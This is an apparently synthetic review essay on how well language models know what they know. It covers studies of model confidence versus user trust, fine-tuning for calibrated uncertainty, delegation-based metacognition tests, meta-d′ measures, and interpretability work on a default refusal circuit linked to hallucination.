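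Cognitive scientists have begun to study language models, and in much of the borrowing between the two fields, psychologists are using methods from model research. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used P(True) to measure a model's confidence on trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, they followed the method in OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

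They tested how much of that confidence reaches the user. 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probabilities. The models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the users' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Users also consistently overestimated the models' accuracy.

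In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure", so they understood the hedge. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated a system that matches its tone to the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. This narrowed the gap between models and users in both calibration and discrimination. The approach resembles what Mielke and colleagues had done with BlenderBot, except that real users judged the result. Matching tone to confidence did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they knew too little to replace the answers they doubted.

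Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have caused the misleading explanations, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that a model that has committed to an answer may then produce text that supports it. They changed only the prompts, and no developer is known to have changed its training in response.

In a later study, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers and two colleagues did train models to state confidence in their answers more accurately. The table gives the AUROC of that confidence before and after training on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and TriviaQA together.

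| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (not in training) | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine (not in training) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench, law (not in training) | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The skill carried over to questions about misconceptions and medicine, but hardly to law. Training on only one of the three sets barely helped on the other two, and training on mathematics alone lowered the figure for trivia from 0.68 to 0.65. P(IK) had also needed training data from several subjects. Training the model to compare questions, instead of rating its confidence in one, did little for its stated confidence. The study offers developers a method, but it is an academic experiment, and there is no sign that any developer has adopted it.

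### Comparing models with people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and chatbots to make the same kinds of confidence judgments. Both tended to be overconfident. People usually lowered their estimates after doing badly on a task, but some of the chatbots did not.

In another comparison, neuroscientists and models tried to distinguish a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes both groups as "calibrated" because they were right more often when they were more confident. That is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration, because the researchers only ranked the models' confidence, which they measured by the difference between a model's scores for the two abstracts. Both studies compare finished systems and have no known effect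 on training.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted tests from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by opting out of a hard trial. Ackerman preferred not to ask models about their confidence, since they are trained on a great deal of human writing about self-knowledge and can imitate it. In his Delegate Game, a model is shown how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible.

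If a model can use its own confidence, it should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared each decision to answer or pass with the model's earlier result on the same question, controlling for cues such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when he used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of its earlier result. This suggests that models make some use of an internal signal, but that the signal only weakly predicts whether their answers are correct.

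Models also used misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better by delegating than the stronger partner would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

OpenAI's models almost always leaned toward answering questions themselves, even when the teammate was better. Ackerman takes this as a sign that post-training shapes how a model uses its confidence. The tendency fits GPT-5's readiness to guess on AA-Omniscience. However, he compared only finished models and couldn't identify which part of the training was responsible. His results describe an effect of training, and no developer is known to have acted on them.

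### Separating self-knowledge from ability

These comparisons can mislead because a model that does well on a task will often have a higher AUROC than one that does poorly, even if it is no better at using the information it has. Psychologists address this problem with signal detection theory. They measure task performance by d′, the distance between the evidence for right and wrong options in units of its random variation. Meta-d′, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person used all the available evidence to form them.

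The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures how efficiently confidence uses that evidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and the confidence ratings reflect only half of the sensitivity shown in the answers. Koriat and Goldsmith had complained that signal detection theory, as memory researchers then applied it, couldn't separate what people remember from how well they monitor it. *No Special K!* (2007) addressed this problem with a version of the theory that covers confidence, using questions from the American SAT and penalties for wrong answers.

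*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) connects such measures to abstention, using a related measure of how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answers are right. Models that scored higher on this measure gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (rank correlation 0.80). Their final accuracy still depended mainly on their accuracy without abstaining, so a more knowledgeable model can remain more accurate than one whose confidence is more informative.

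However, no single figure describes a model's self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that both calibration and sensitivity vary with the task, the subject and the model. A developer could use these measures to decide whether a cautious model needs better confidence or only a different threshold. So far they have been used to describe models, and no developer is known to train on them.

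### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered short questions. They found that a pattern of activity that leads the model to decline was on by default when a user asked a question. Recognizing a familiar name switched it off. The model could say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name. When the researchers artificially turned on the activity associated with familiar names, the model invented an answer for Batkin.

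This also suggests that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model doesn't know the particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written.

People also mistake familiarity with a question for knowledge of its answer. Koriat and Goldsmith cite experiments in which showing people part of a question in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing the answer without improving their memory for it.

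The interventions make this stronger evidence than a correlation would be, but they cover only one model and a few simple prompts. Post-training presumably produced the refusal, since there is no reason for a base model to decline by default, and Anthropic has said that it trains Claude not to hallucinate. The researchers were therefore explaining the effect of earlier training, and Anthropic is not known to have changed that training because of what they found.
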